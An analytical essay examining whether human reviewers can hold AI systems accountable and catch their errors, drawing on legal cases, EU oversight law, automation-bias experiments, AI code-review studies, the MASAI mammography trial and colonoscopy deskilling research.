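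In its final report in November 2019, the board named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone had been streaming a television programme, and the investigators thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. They also criticised Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that develops when people monitor automated systems. Uber had earlier reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one.

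In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the driver, Vasquez, for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash, but only Vasquez was convicted of a crime.

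The case supports Doctorow's premise about who takes the blame, but it is less clear that the blame was unfair. Vasquez could have braked, and looking at a phone is a more serious lapse than failing to notice something while watching the road. Uber's responsibility lay in its much earlier decision to have one person watch a mostly reliable system alone, the kind of task Bainbridge had warned that people cannot do well for long. It is easier to prosecute a driver for a lapse in the final seconds than a company for a staffing decision, even when both contributed to the death.

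### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case decided in February 2024, the airline tried and failed to avoid blame for its chatbot's wrong answer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page linked from the answer, did not allow claims after travel.

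Air Canada refused the refund. Before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, the airline argued that it was not liable for information the chatbot had provided. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, found it negligent, and ordered it to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

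If Air Canada had won, the chatbot would have become an accountability sink in Davies's sense, because nobody would have been liable for the answer a customer relied on. The ruling is a counterexample to the idea that automation lets companies avoid responsibility. But it is a small-claims decision, so it does not bind other courts. Also, no employee had reviewed the chatbot's answer, so the airline had no human in the loop to blame.

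Adding such an employee would probably not have changed who paid. Courts in Canada, as in other common-law countries, generally hold employers liable for their employees' negligence at work. Moffatt could still have claimed compensation from the airline, but the airline could also have disciplined or dismissed the reviewer. A freelancer such as Buscaglia has less protection because companies are not usually liable for the negligence of independent contractors.

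### Laws that require human oversight

Governments often require a human in the loop so that someone can prevent a machine's errors or answer for them. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in US policy on AI in government. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms.

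Green found three approaches to human oversight. Some policies restrict decisions that a machine makes without human involvement. Others require that officials remain free to depart from an algorithm's recommendation. A third group requires human involvement to be "meaningful", which usually means the reviewer must understand the system and have the authority to overrule it.

All three assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and Green argues that research on how people use such systems, examined in the next section, contradicts this. He also argues that the policies make it easier to adopt flawed algorithms. An agency can answer concerns about a system by promising that an official will review its output. Vendors and agencies can then advertise the algorithm as better than human judgement while citing the human reviewer to defend it from scrutiny. If the official misses an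 error, the agency can blame that person and leave the decision to adopt the system unexamined.

One of his examples is from Detroit, where police arrested Robert Williams for theft in January 2020 after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a man in a shop's security video. The police chief later blamed sloppy investigative work. The investigators had done too little to confirm the match, and unlike the Air France pilots, they had time to do more. But blaming them drew attention away from whether the department should have been using the software in that way. In a 2024 settlement, the city paid Williams and agreed to limit how its police use facial recognition.

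Green proposes placing the burden of proof on the agency before it adopts an algorithm. First, the agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. Then the public or its representatives would review that justification and decide whether to approve it. For example, an agency that wanted caseworkers to review risk scores would have to test whether they corrected wrong scores under realistic conditions.

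The proposal would make it harder to install a reviewer merely for reassurance. But it does not specify how many errors a reviewer must catch, so an agency could design an easy test. Green inferred his claim about false security from the policies and from research on human oversight. He did not compare agencies with and without oversight rules to see which adopted worse algorithms.

Crootof and colleagues similarly want lawmakers to regulate the whole system of people and machines, and to decide what each human is there to do. Their list of possible roles separates correcting errors from being accountable for them. A person can be well placed to be held accountable, because they have a name and a licence that a court can identify, yet have little chance of correcting the errors.

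The European Union's AI Act puts more of the responsibility on the companies that build AI systems. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and requires developers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs of malfunction
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence says it is wrong
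- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

When a system identifies someone from biometric data such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

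These duties are more specific than a bare requirement for human review, and they would rule out using a reviewer who has no power to say no. But making someone aware of automation bias does not necessarily prevent it. Article 14 also sets no minimum for the share of errors overseers catch or the time they have for each decision. An employer could satisfy much of its wording while giving a well-trained reviewer too many cases.

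None of this applies yet. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The trade association Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

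### How mock jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

A reviewer with the legal power to overrule a machine may still hesitate if doing so is risky. Few malpractice cases involving AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have used hypothetical cases to study how jurors might assign blame.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University gave more than 1,300 people accounts of a radiologist being sued for missing an abnormality, which in one account was a brain bleed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when that account did not mention AI. Half did when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three quarters did when the AI had found it and the radiologist disagreed.

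The radiologist made the same mistake each time, so the increase came entirely from the AI's result. Agreeing with the AI gave little protection by comparison, since a difference of about six points could easily be chance in groups of this size. The jurors' reaction makes some sense, because an alert gives a radiologist a reason to look again. That reason is weaker if the AI raises many false alarms, and jurors were more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong. When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third once jurors knew how often the AI's negative results were mistaken.

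In a second experiment by the same group, all 282 participants read about a radiologist who rejected an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% found the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it. The share was 53% when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result.

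The two workflows resemble the good and bad uses of AI in Doctorow's radiology example. A hospital that asks for an independent first reading gives its radiologists more protection from blame, but has to pay for the extra time. If it asks them only to review the AI's findings, it saves time but exposes them to harsher judgement for the same error. The radiologists may have no say in which workflow they use. The experiment did not test a scan on which the AI had missed the problem, and AJMC (2026) notes that it is unknown whether reading twice would help in that case.

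Jurors punish some disagreements with an AI more than others. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice before the patient came to harm. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and extended it to Germany. The doctor in the story chose a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer, and participants rated how reasonable the decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

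When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants considered it less reasonable to reject the advice than to accept it. When it recommended an unusual dose, accepting and rejecting the advice received similar ratings. Rearranging the average US ratings by the dose the doctor actually gave helps explain why:

| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
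|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Doctors lost 0.42 points for going against the AI, whichever dose they gave, and 0.29 points for departing from standard care. When a doctor rejects unusual advice, the benefit of following standard care roughly cancels the penalty for contradicting the AI. A doctor who rejects standard advice receives both penalties.

German courts rely heavily on medical experts, so Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians. The physicians were more lenient overall than the potential jurors, but they too rated rejecting standard advice (5.31) below accepting it (6.03).

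These are reactions to short written stories, without lawyers, expert witnesses or jury deliberation. They also concern cases in which the patient has already been harmed, and leave out those in which a doctor correctly overrules the AI. Still, they suggest that blame may discourage the independent judgement that human oversight is supposed to provide. Grayson Baird, one of the Brown researchers, warns that radiologists who fear disagreeing with an AI will order unnecessary follow-up tests, which add costs and make patients anxious.

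### When an answerable professional protects the public

Putting a named professional in charge can still protect people. A doctor who may lose a licence has a strong reason to check work carefully and reject anything unsafe, whereas punishing software would achieve nothing. Elish herself considers it reasonable to hold people accountable for this reason. Patients also benefit from knowing who made a decision and whom to ask about it.

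This defence works when the professional can act on the responsibility. Radiologists are well placed to protect patients if they read the scan first, have time to look again and can overrule the AI without their employer penalising them for slowness. Holding them responsible for a careless reading is then fair and likely to make readings more careful. Threatening a radiologist who has only seconds per scan does not give them more time, and may lead them to accept the AI's finding whenever disagreeing looks more dangerous to their career.

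Moffatt's case shows that a person can be compensated without a named professional taking the blame. Holding the company liable also gives it a reason to provide enough time and staff for careful checking, if it expects errors to cost more than hurrying saves. Radiologists disagree about whether they alone should be responsible. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm involving an AI system, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

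## Can a person catch the machine's errors?

Doctorow's second premise is that the workers left after automation must check more output than they can check well. An employer could fix a lack of time by hiring more people, but psychologists have found other limits on checking that extra staff would not necessarily remove. People who watch for rare events notice fewer of them the longer they watch, and they are more likely to miss things they seldom see. They also tend to accept a machine's answer even when it is wrong.

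### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, Britain's Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test in which a pointer moved around a blank clock face in small steps, about one a second, and occasionally jumped twice as far. Observers watched for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump. In results published in 1948, they missed about one jump in six during the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement.

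Mackworth's clock test closely resembles the job of Uber's safety driver in Tempe. It is less like reviewing a document, because a reviewer can reread the text or take a break, while each double jump of the clock hand was over in a moment. Even at the end of two hours, the observers caught nearly three quarters of the jumps.

Even a rested reviewer is more likely to miss errors when they are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among pictures of overlapping objects, as an airport screener looks for weapons in an X-ray of a bag. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only one picture in a hundred did, they missed 30%. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and become more inclined to answer "no". Some of these misses are slips of the hand. In a 2007 experiment by Mathias Fleck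 and Stephen Mitroff, volunteers who were allowed to correct their previous answer missed far fewer rare targets.

Rarity matters in medicine because most people who attend screening are healthy. Radiologists in Sweden's breast-screening programme find about five cancers per 1,000 women. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) tested radiologists on mammograms (breast X-rays) from women of whom half had cancer, about a hundred times the share found in the programme. Including so many cancers lets an experiment use fewer images, but it may overstate how well people find cancers in ordinary work.

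### Following wrong advice

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to accept an error they would have recognised on their own. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on this in radiology. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

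| Radiologists | Correct when the AI's rating was right | Correct when the AI's rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 images with wrong advice, a typical inexperienced radiologist gave the right rating only two or three times. Very experienced radiologists did better but were still right only five or six times.

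These figures compare good advice with bad advice, and do not show how the radiologists would have done with no advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, also points out that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice rather than testing a working product. The ratings were wrong in 30% of the main set, far more often than a hospital should tolerate. A more accurate tool would mislead radiologists less often, but they might also trust it more when it was wrong.

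A smaller experiment on brain scans did include a comparison without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 cases, with and without an AI's marks. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers correctly called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers were correct in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. With only about three readers at each experience level, this is weak evidence that the AI's errors don't mislead experts, particularly since experts were misled in the mammography experiment.

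Radiologists can also err by trusting the AI when it finds nothing. Knowable Magazine calls this "automation complacency", a loss of vigilance that develops while working with a highly reliable system. More scepticism alone would not solve the problem, because the AI may have detected something real that the radiologist cannot see. Charles Kahn, who edits a radiology journal on AI, told the magazine that it is "really challenging" to know whether the AI is right or wrong in such cases.

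### Do AI errors look more plausible than human ones?

Doctorow argues that reviewers face a difficulty specific to AI, because its mistakes look like what they expect to see. Language models produce the most likely continuation of a text, he argues, so their mistakes are "the most statistically probable ways of being wrong". Their output follows a regular pattern even where the world is irregular, whereas a human author's mistakes tend to be erratic and stand out. His example is the invented package "huggingface-cli".

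Some evidence is consistent with this. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), students mostly reported catching fabricated citations and facts. The researchers suspect that students reported these errors most because they are easy to look up, while flawed reasoning went unnoticed. That inference is reasonable, but a survey of the errors people noticed cannot show how many they missed. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), Hümmer, Durner and colleagues gave mathematical problems to students and staff at a German institute, nearly all of whom used ChatGPT daily. On the hardest problem, fewer than half answered correctly, and belief that the answer was right exceeded accuracy by nearly 35 percentage points. But only 23 people took part in that round, and the study had no comparison group without AI.

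Other evidence suggests that many AI errors are easy to spot. Nina Kottler, a radiologist and medical AI executive, told Knowable Magazine that otherwise reliable systems make "silly" mistakes that no person would make. She worries that these mistakes lead radiologists to dismiss the AI when it is right. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 samples of code written by people and by three AI models that are now old. The AI code was simpler and more repetitive, and it more often contained unused elements and leftover debugging code, which a reviewer can see at a glance. It also contained more high-risk security vulnerabilities, which are much harder to see.

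Doctorow's explanation is also incomplete for current models. Besides training coding models to predict text, developers now reward them for producing code that passes tests. A program that uses an invented package name usually fails as soon as someone runs it, unless someone has registered that name. Automated tests catch conspicuous errors before a person reads the code, but miss errors they were not written to detect. A reviewer may therefore see mainly subtle errors, but tests filter code written by people in the same way.

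A direct test would plant AI errors and human errors of equal seriousness in the same material and compare how many of each reviewers caught. None of these studies did that. An AI's remaining errors are plausibly hard to spot, but it is not established that they are harder to spot than a competent colleague's.

### How programmers review AI-written code

Programmers usually submit a change to a shared project as a "pull request", which someone reviews before merging it into the code. AI agents now submit many of these, and the records are public for open-source projects. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied about seven months of reviews in 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and explicit requests for changes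 halved, from 11.2% of reviews to 5.6%. Reviewers also commented less on specific lines, averaging 1.01 comments per review among the earliest reviews and 0.79 among the latest.

The researchers think that reviewers had grown used to the AI's pull requests and were checking them less carefully. They found that the size of these pull requests had not fallen, and that approval of human-written code in the same projects had gone down, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient. But the AI agents were also updated during those months, and the study did not measure the quality of their code. If the code improved, approving more of it was sensible. The fall in comments doesn't prove that reviewers were less careful either, because an approval needs less explanation than a request for changes.

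Two experiments suggest that programmers do not automatically trust code because an AI wrote it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as AI-generated. Participants spent longer looking at the labelled code, up to 60% longer for more complex passages. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, hardly changed.

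In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), Iannone, Camporese and colleagues asked 111 students and 14 professionals to choose between two AI-written fixes for a security flaw. After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a person had written one of the fixes. Most ignored this, but some switched to the fix labelled as human. A label can evidently make people either more or less suspicious of AI, but neither experiment measured how many bugs the reviewers caught.

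In open-source projects, people often leave no recorded review of a pull request. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared pull requests by AI agents and by people in the same projects. About 71% of the agents' pull requests received a recorded review. A person took part in reviewing 42% of those, and AI reviewers alone handled the rest. For reviewed pull requests written by people, a person took part in 47%. The gap is small, and maintainers may read code without leaving a comment. When people do take part, AI code appears to require somewhat more work. Zhong and colleagues, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), examined 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds of human review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

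AI reviewers can now catch many bugs that people miss. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past pull requests from open-source projects, each containing a bug that developers later confirmed. The reviewers examined the original code without being told that it contained a bug. The best reviewer identified 71.9% of the bugs in its five most important comments, compared with 47.7% for a model released about five months earlier.

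Some of these bugs had escaped the original review and were found only after the code was merged. The best AI reviewer still caught 64.2% of them. This supports the claim that human review misses serious errors, but it also shows that the human reviewer does not have to be the only safeguard. The benchmark did not penalise false alarms, which take up a reviewer's time. The AI reviewers also did much worse on a large company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project.

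People and AI notice different things. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of instruction files, which tell coding agents how to behave in a project. In 109 of 139 cases where a person and an AI both reviewed the same AI-written file, the person raised a concern that the AI had missed. AI comments were mostly about formatting, consistency and broken references, while people more often noticed that something was missing, untrue or out of date. The researchers then gave three AI reviewers 446 pull requests on which people had raised 1,912 valid concerns, and the best reviewer reproduced only 3.9% of those concerns. That figure depends on a strict definition of a match, and the test did not count valid concerns that only the AI raised.

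Omissions were also hard to detect in scientific papers. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak had created the seven errors that every system missed by deleting information from a paper. A human reviewer is therefore most useful for deciding what a text should contain, which requires more knowledge of the subject than scanning it for mistakes.

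Giving a reviewer an AI's comments does not guarantee better results. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which expert developers given AI-generated reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

### When the AI is better than its supervisor

Catching errors is only half of a supervisor's task, since a supervisor can also overrule an answer that was right. Researchers measure the net effect by comparing people with AI against each of them alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed the results as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores:

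$$g \approx \frac{\text{average of the combination} - \text{average of the alternative}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), which is called augmentation in the terms used for centaur chess. But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23), so there was no synergy.

The average conceals two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better than people, adding them made the result worse than the AI's alone (*g* = −0.54). One experiment, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an illustration, had both outcomes with the same design and an equally accurate AI:

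| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. People who could barely tell fake reviews from real ones had no good basis for deciding when to overrule the AI. Bainbridge had described the same problem in control rooms.

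The 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis* restricted to generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. As in the earlier analysis, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 comparisons included a test of the AI alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage.

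Laboratory experiments may underestimate what experienced teams can do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that most experiments never told participants whether their decisions had been right. Participants therefore had little chance to learn when the AI was unreliable. Experiments that gave feedback showed somewhat better results, though the difference was tentative. Many workers lack this feedback too. A programmer may hear about a bug within days, but a radiologist may not learn of a missed cancer for years, if at all.

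These results support Doctorow's claim that people supervise AI poorly, but weaken his assumption that the public suffers because too little human judgement remains. If an AI is more accurate than its supervisor on a task, letting the supervisor overrule it more freely could make outcomes worse.

### Breast screening with AI in Sweden

The best evidence against the premise comes from a trial of real patients, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial tested whether AI could reduce their workload without missing more cancers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women at four sites to standard double reading or to reading with AI.

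An AI program gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on images scoring 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but the marks were hidden, and they were told to turn them on only at the end of a reading. The radiologists made the final decision on whether to recall a woman for more tests.

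Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms.

A higher detection rate is not conclusive, because screening can find slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that did not detect them and before the next one, or within two years. These include cancers that the radiologist or the AI should have seen. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported slightly fewer interval cancers in the AI group.

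| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

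The difference in interval cancers could easily be chance. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This met the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, which allowed a rate up to 20% higher, but it did not show that AI-supported screening reduced interval cancers.

The interval cancers are important because only one radiologist read the images of most women in the AI group. If the AI wrongly gave a cancer a low score, no second radiologist read the images, and the score encouraged the first to expect nothing. Widespread automation complacency should therefore have produced more interval cancers, but there was no increase.

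The radiologists also rejected many of the AI's warnings. The program flagged 655 mammograms as extra-high risk, and the instructions were to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of them and rejected the other 400 or so warnings, which prevented many false alarms. Some of the rejections may have been mistakes, but the group's high sensitivity suggests that few were.

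The researchers also showed radiologists the risk scores to create what they called a "beneficial bias", so that readers would search harder where cancer was more common and raise fewer false alarms where it was rare. The same tendency that makes people miss rare errors can help when a machine sorts the cases well.

MASAI differs from the arrangement Doctorow condemns. The radiologists examined each image themselves before seeing the AI's marks, and nobody asked them to work faster. Fourteen of the 16 had more than five years of experience reading screening mammograms. The trial tested one AI program on images from one manufacturer's machines, and measured workload in readings, not hours. It also did not test the radiologists with the AI switched off, which a study of skill loss would have to do.

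Other prospective studies found smaller gains. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a Swedish study that replaced one of two radiologists with AI detected about 4% more cancers, which was close to no difference statistically. A Korean study, in which one radiologist read each image, found 13.8% more cancers with AI support.

Even so, the Swedish MASAI programme shows that saving labour and protecting patients need not conflict. In Doctorow's favourable example, the hospital had to accept slower reading in return for a second opinion. MASAI needed far fewer readings and found more cancers, while radiologists kept the final decision.

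### Fewer errors, and a smaller share of them caught

Better AI changes how many errors there are to catch as well as how well people catch them. Suppose that an AI produces *N* items, a share *e* of them contain an error, and a reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors. The number that get through is:

$$N \times e \times (1-c)$$

If 5% of 1,000 items contain errors and the reviewer catches 80% of them, 10 of the 50 errors get through. Suppose a better AI makes errors in only 0.5% of items, and the reviewer sees errors so rarely that they catch just 40%. Then only 3 of the 5 errors get through. The output is safer even though the reviewer has become half as good at finding errors. The middle column of the table shows a case where the AI improves less.

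| Per 1,000 items | 5% error rate | 2% error rate | 0.5% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 50 | 20 | 5 |
| Share caught | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Errors caught | 40 | 8 | 2 |
| Errors that get through | 10 | 12 | 3 |
| Items read for each error caught | 25 | 125 | 500 |

These numbers are invented, and the fall from 80% to 40% is steeper than in the airport-style experiment, where the share of tools that volunteers found fell from 93% to 70%. In this example, a modest improvement in the AI can make the output worse if reviewers relax too much, as in the middle column. A large improvement can't, because once the error rate falls below 1%, fewer than 10 errors get through even if the reviewer catches none. This assumes that all errors are equally serious. Three errors from the better AI could do more harm than ten if they are the dangerous ones.

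The formula also leaves out correct items that the reviewer wrongly changes. At a 5% error rate, the reviewer catches 40 errors and could wrongly change up to 39 of the 950 correct items while still reducing the total number of errors. At 0.5%, they catch two, so wrongly changing three of the 995 correct items would increase the total. This may help explain why people in the experiments often made the results worse when the AI was better than they were.

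The second premise therefore holds in a limited form. People are poor at catching rare errors and at rejecting wrong advice, especially if they see the advice before forming their own view. Whether this leaves the public worse off depends on how accurate the AI is and what it replaces. In Swedish breast screening, the results were better than before.

The consequences for the worker also depend on how the employer responds to the better AI. If the reviewer still checks 1,000 items, they answer for three missed errors instead of ten. But the employer might raise the load to 5,000 items, since so few contain errors. Even if the reviewer still caught 40% of the errors, they would miss 15. Each customer would be safer than under the old system, but the reviewer would answer for 50% more missed errors.

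## Do experienced workers lose skill when AI helps them?

Doctorow's fourth premise is that people who check work without doing it themselves lose the skill to spot errors. More time would help a hurried reviewer, but not one who had lost this skill.

Most of the direct evidence on experienced workers comes from colonoscopy, because clinics record what each doctor finds and some have switched the AI on and off. The results conflict, and the most widely cited study has serious weaknesses.

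### What a good test needs

A good test of skill loss measures how workers perform without AI before and after a period of using it. The cases in both measurements need to be comparable, since even a skilled doctor will find fewer tumours in healthier patients. The period also has to be long enough for a skill to fade. But workers may gain experience over several years, which could hide a loss unless researchers also follow a similar group who never used AI.

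The timing of the second test affects what it measures. Someone used to an AI's marks may search less carefully on the first day without them and recover within a week. If their performance is still low after several weeks of unassisted work, lost skill is the better explanation. The strongest study would randomly assign workers to use AI or go without it, then test both groups repeatedly on the same recorded cases. Each of the main colonoscopy studies did only part of this.

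### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel to look for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. AI programs mark suspected polyps on the doctor's screen during the examination.

The usual measure of how well a doctor searches is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But the rate doesn't count any adenomas after the first in each colonoscopy, and it depends heavily on who the patients are.

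*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The clinics were in a trial that switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so the study could compare colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with those from days without AI in the three months after. It excluded each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

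Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 colonoscopies done without it, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for this fall of six percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

Medical researchers often express such changes as an odds ratio. If $p_1$ is the detection rate before and $p_2$ the rate after, then:

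$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_2/(1-p_2)}{p_1/(1-p_1)} = \frac{0.224/0.776}{0.284/0.716} \approx 0.73$$

A ratio of 1 would mean no change. When the researchers adjusted for the patients' age, sex and symptoms, and for differences between doctors, the ratio was 0.69 (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

### Other explanations for the Polish drop

The trial randomised patients between AI and no AI, but it could not randomise them between the periods before and after the AI arrived. An important difference between those periods was that Poland suspended its national bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI.

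The later patients were slightly younger and included more men. Without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but only 14.8% of younger ones. The researchers adjusted for age only by splitting patients into two groups at 60. They also had no recorded reason for the examination in 37% of cases. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks differences between the patients probably still affected the result.

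The heavier caseload could also have made doctors hurry. The researchers had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the scope. A doctor who spends less time looking will probably find fewer adenomas, even with no loss of skill. If that happened, it would support Doctorow's complaint about the pace of work but not his claim about skill.

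In the same three months, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on days when the AI was on. This rate was higher than on days when it was off but lower than before the AI arrived, although the drop from the earlier rate could be chance. The doctors may have lost skill, with the AI making up for only part of the loss. The rate would also have fallen if the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were rushing, and the study cannot show which explanation is right.

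In the same figures, AI appears to help by 2.9 percentage points when days with AI are compared with days without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit by making this kind of comparison, because the doctors in the comparison group had also been using AI and may have become worse without it. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

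The fall was also uneven. The clinics' after-AI rates in this table come from subtracting their earlier results from their totals:

| Clinic | Before AI | AI-off days afterwards | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

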